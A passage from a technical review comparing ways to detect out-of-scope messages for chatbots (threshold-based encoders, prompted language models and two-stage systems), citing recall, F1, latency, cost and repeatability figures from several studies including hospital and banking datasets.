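A second stage can also undo correct rejections. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) studied conversations with several participants, including patients and a hospital's receptionist robot. BERT alone treated every uncertain message as out-of-domain and had an out-of-domain F1 of 40.7% on the hospital data. When BERT sent those messages to Llama 3 70B instead, F1 fell to zero, although accuracy on known intents rose from 50% to 90%. With a version of DeepSeek-R1, F1 fell to 33.3%.

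Listing only the intents that BERT scored as likely raised DeepSeek's figure to 45.0% and Llama's to 12.1%. The shorter list made little difference on a second dataset, which contains dialogue from television shows. The hospital data contains only 29 conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Confident mistakes never reach the second stage

In the system that Zaera and colleagues built, DistilBERT can't reject anything itself. An out-of-domain message that it accepts with confidence gets a wrong answer, however good the language model is. This limits the whole system:

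out-of-domain recall = share passed on × share of those that the second stage rejects

On the supplement seller's messages, 70% to 96% of out-of-domain messages were passed on to Llama, depending on the threshold. At 70%, recall can't exceed 70% even if Llama makes no mistakes, because the other 30% never reach it. At 96%, measured recall was 74.4%, so Llama rejected about 78% of the out-of-domain messages it received. If it rejected the same share at the 70% setting, recall would be 0.70 × 0.78, or about 54%.

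Near out-of-domain inputs are probably the most likely to be missed, because they resemble the training messages, which makes them easy to rebuild. Lowering the threshold catches more of them but reduces the savings.

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* reverses the order and runs the embedding check first. According to the paper, only that stage rejects messages. The language models after it therefore can't correct a false acceptance, and they never receive the messages it wrongly rejects.

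### How the options compare

The table uses figures from Wang and colleagues for near inputs and from Rodrigues and Vas for most of the costs.

| | Trained encoder with a threshold | Prompted language model | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near out-of-domain recall | 78% to 93% on Banking77 (UniNL) | 16% to 39% on the same tests (ChatGPT, 2023) | Not measured separately |
| Typical latency | 2.4 ms (RoBERTa) | 981 ms (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Low for clear cases, about 1 second for the rest |
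| Price per 1,000 requests | No fee on the operator's own hardware | $0.25 | $0.25 × share passed on |
| Repeatability | Same result while the model and code stay fixed | Can change with the prompt or model version | Depends on both parts |
| Adjustment | Change one number | Rewrite the prompt and test again | Change the threshold, the prompt or both |

A prompted model costs more to use when the prompt is longer, so listing many intents with descriptions and examples costs more than listing a few names.

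Researchers have rarely studied whether a large language model gives the same answer each time. Developers can set a model to always choose the most likely next token. Larson and Leach did this, but they queried each model only once per document and prompt. Yin and colleagues shuffled the answer options between runs and reported a margin of error of plus or minus 4.4 points on the main test for one small model, Qwen3-8B. Companies also update hosted models, and Wang and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for later versions of ChatGPT.

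Adding an intent is easiest with a prompted model. A two-stage system also needs its first classifier retrained. In Zaera and colleagues' system, DistilBERT supplies the three options given to Llama, and a new intent won't be among them until somebody retrains DistilBERT. They found that Llama still worked when they changed the intent descriptions after fine-tuning, and they conclude that updating the list takes no extra work, but that conclusion leaves out the retraining.

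The largest gap in the evidence is on near inputs, such as a banking request that the bank's assistant can't handle. CLINC150's out-of-domain queries cover many subjects, so Claude's recall of 85.6% there doesn't show how often it would reject such a request. That figure also comes from one prompt and one small model. Leaving some of Banking77's intents out of a current model's prompt would test near inputs directly. At the price Rodrigues and Vas report, running all 3,080 test messages would cost about a dollar.
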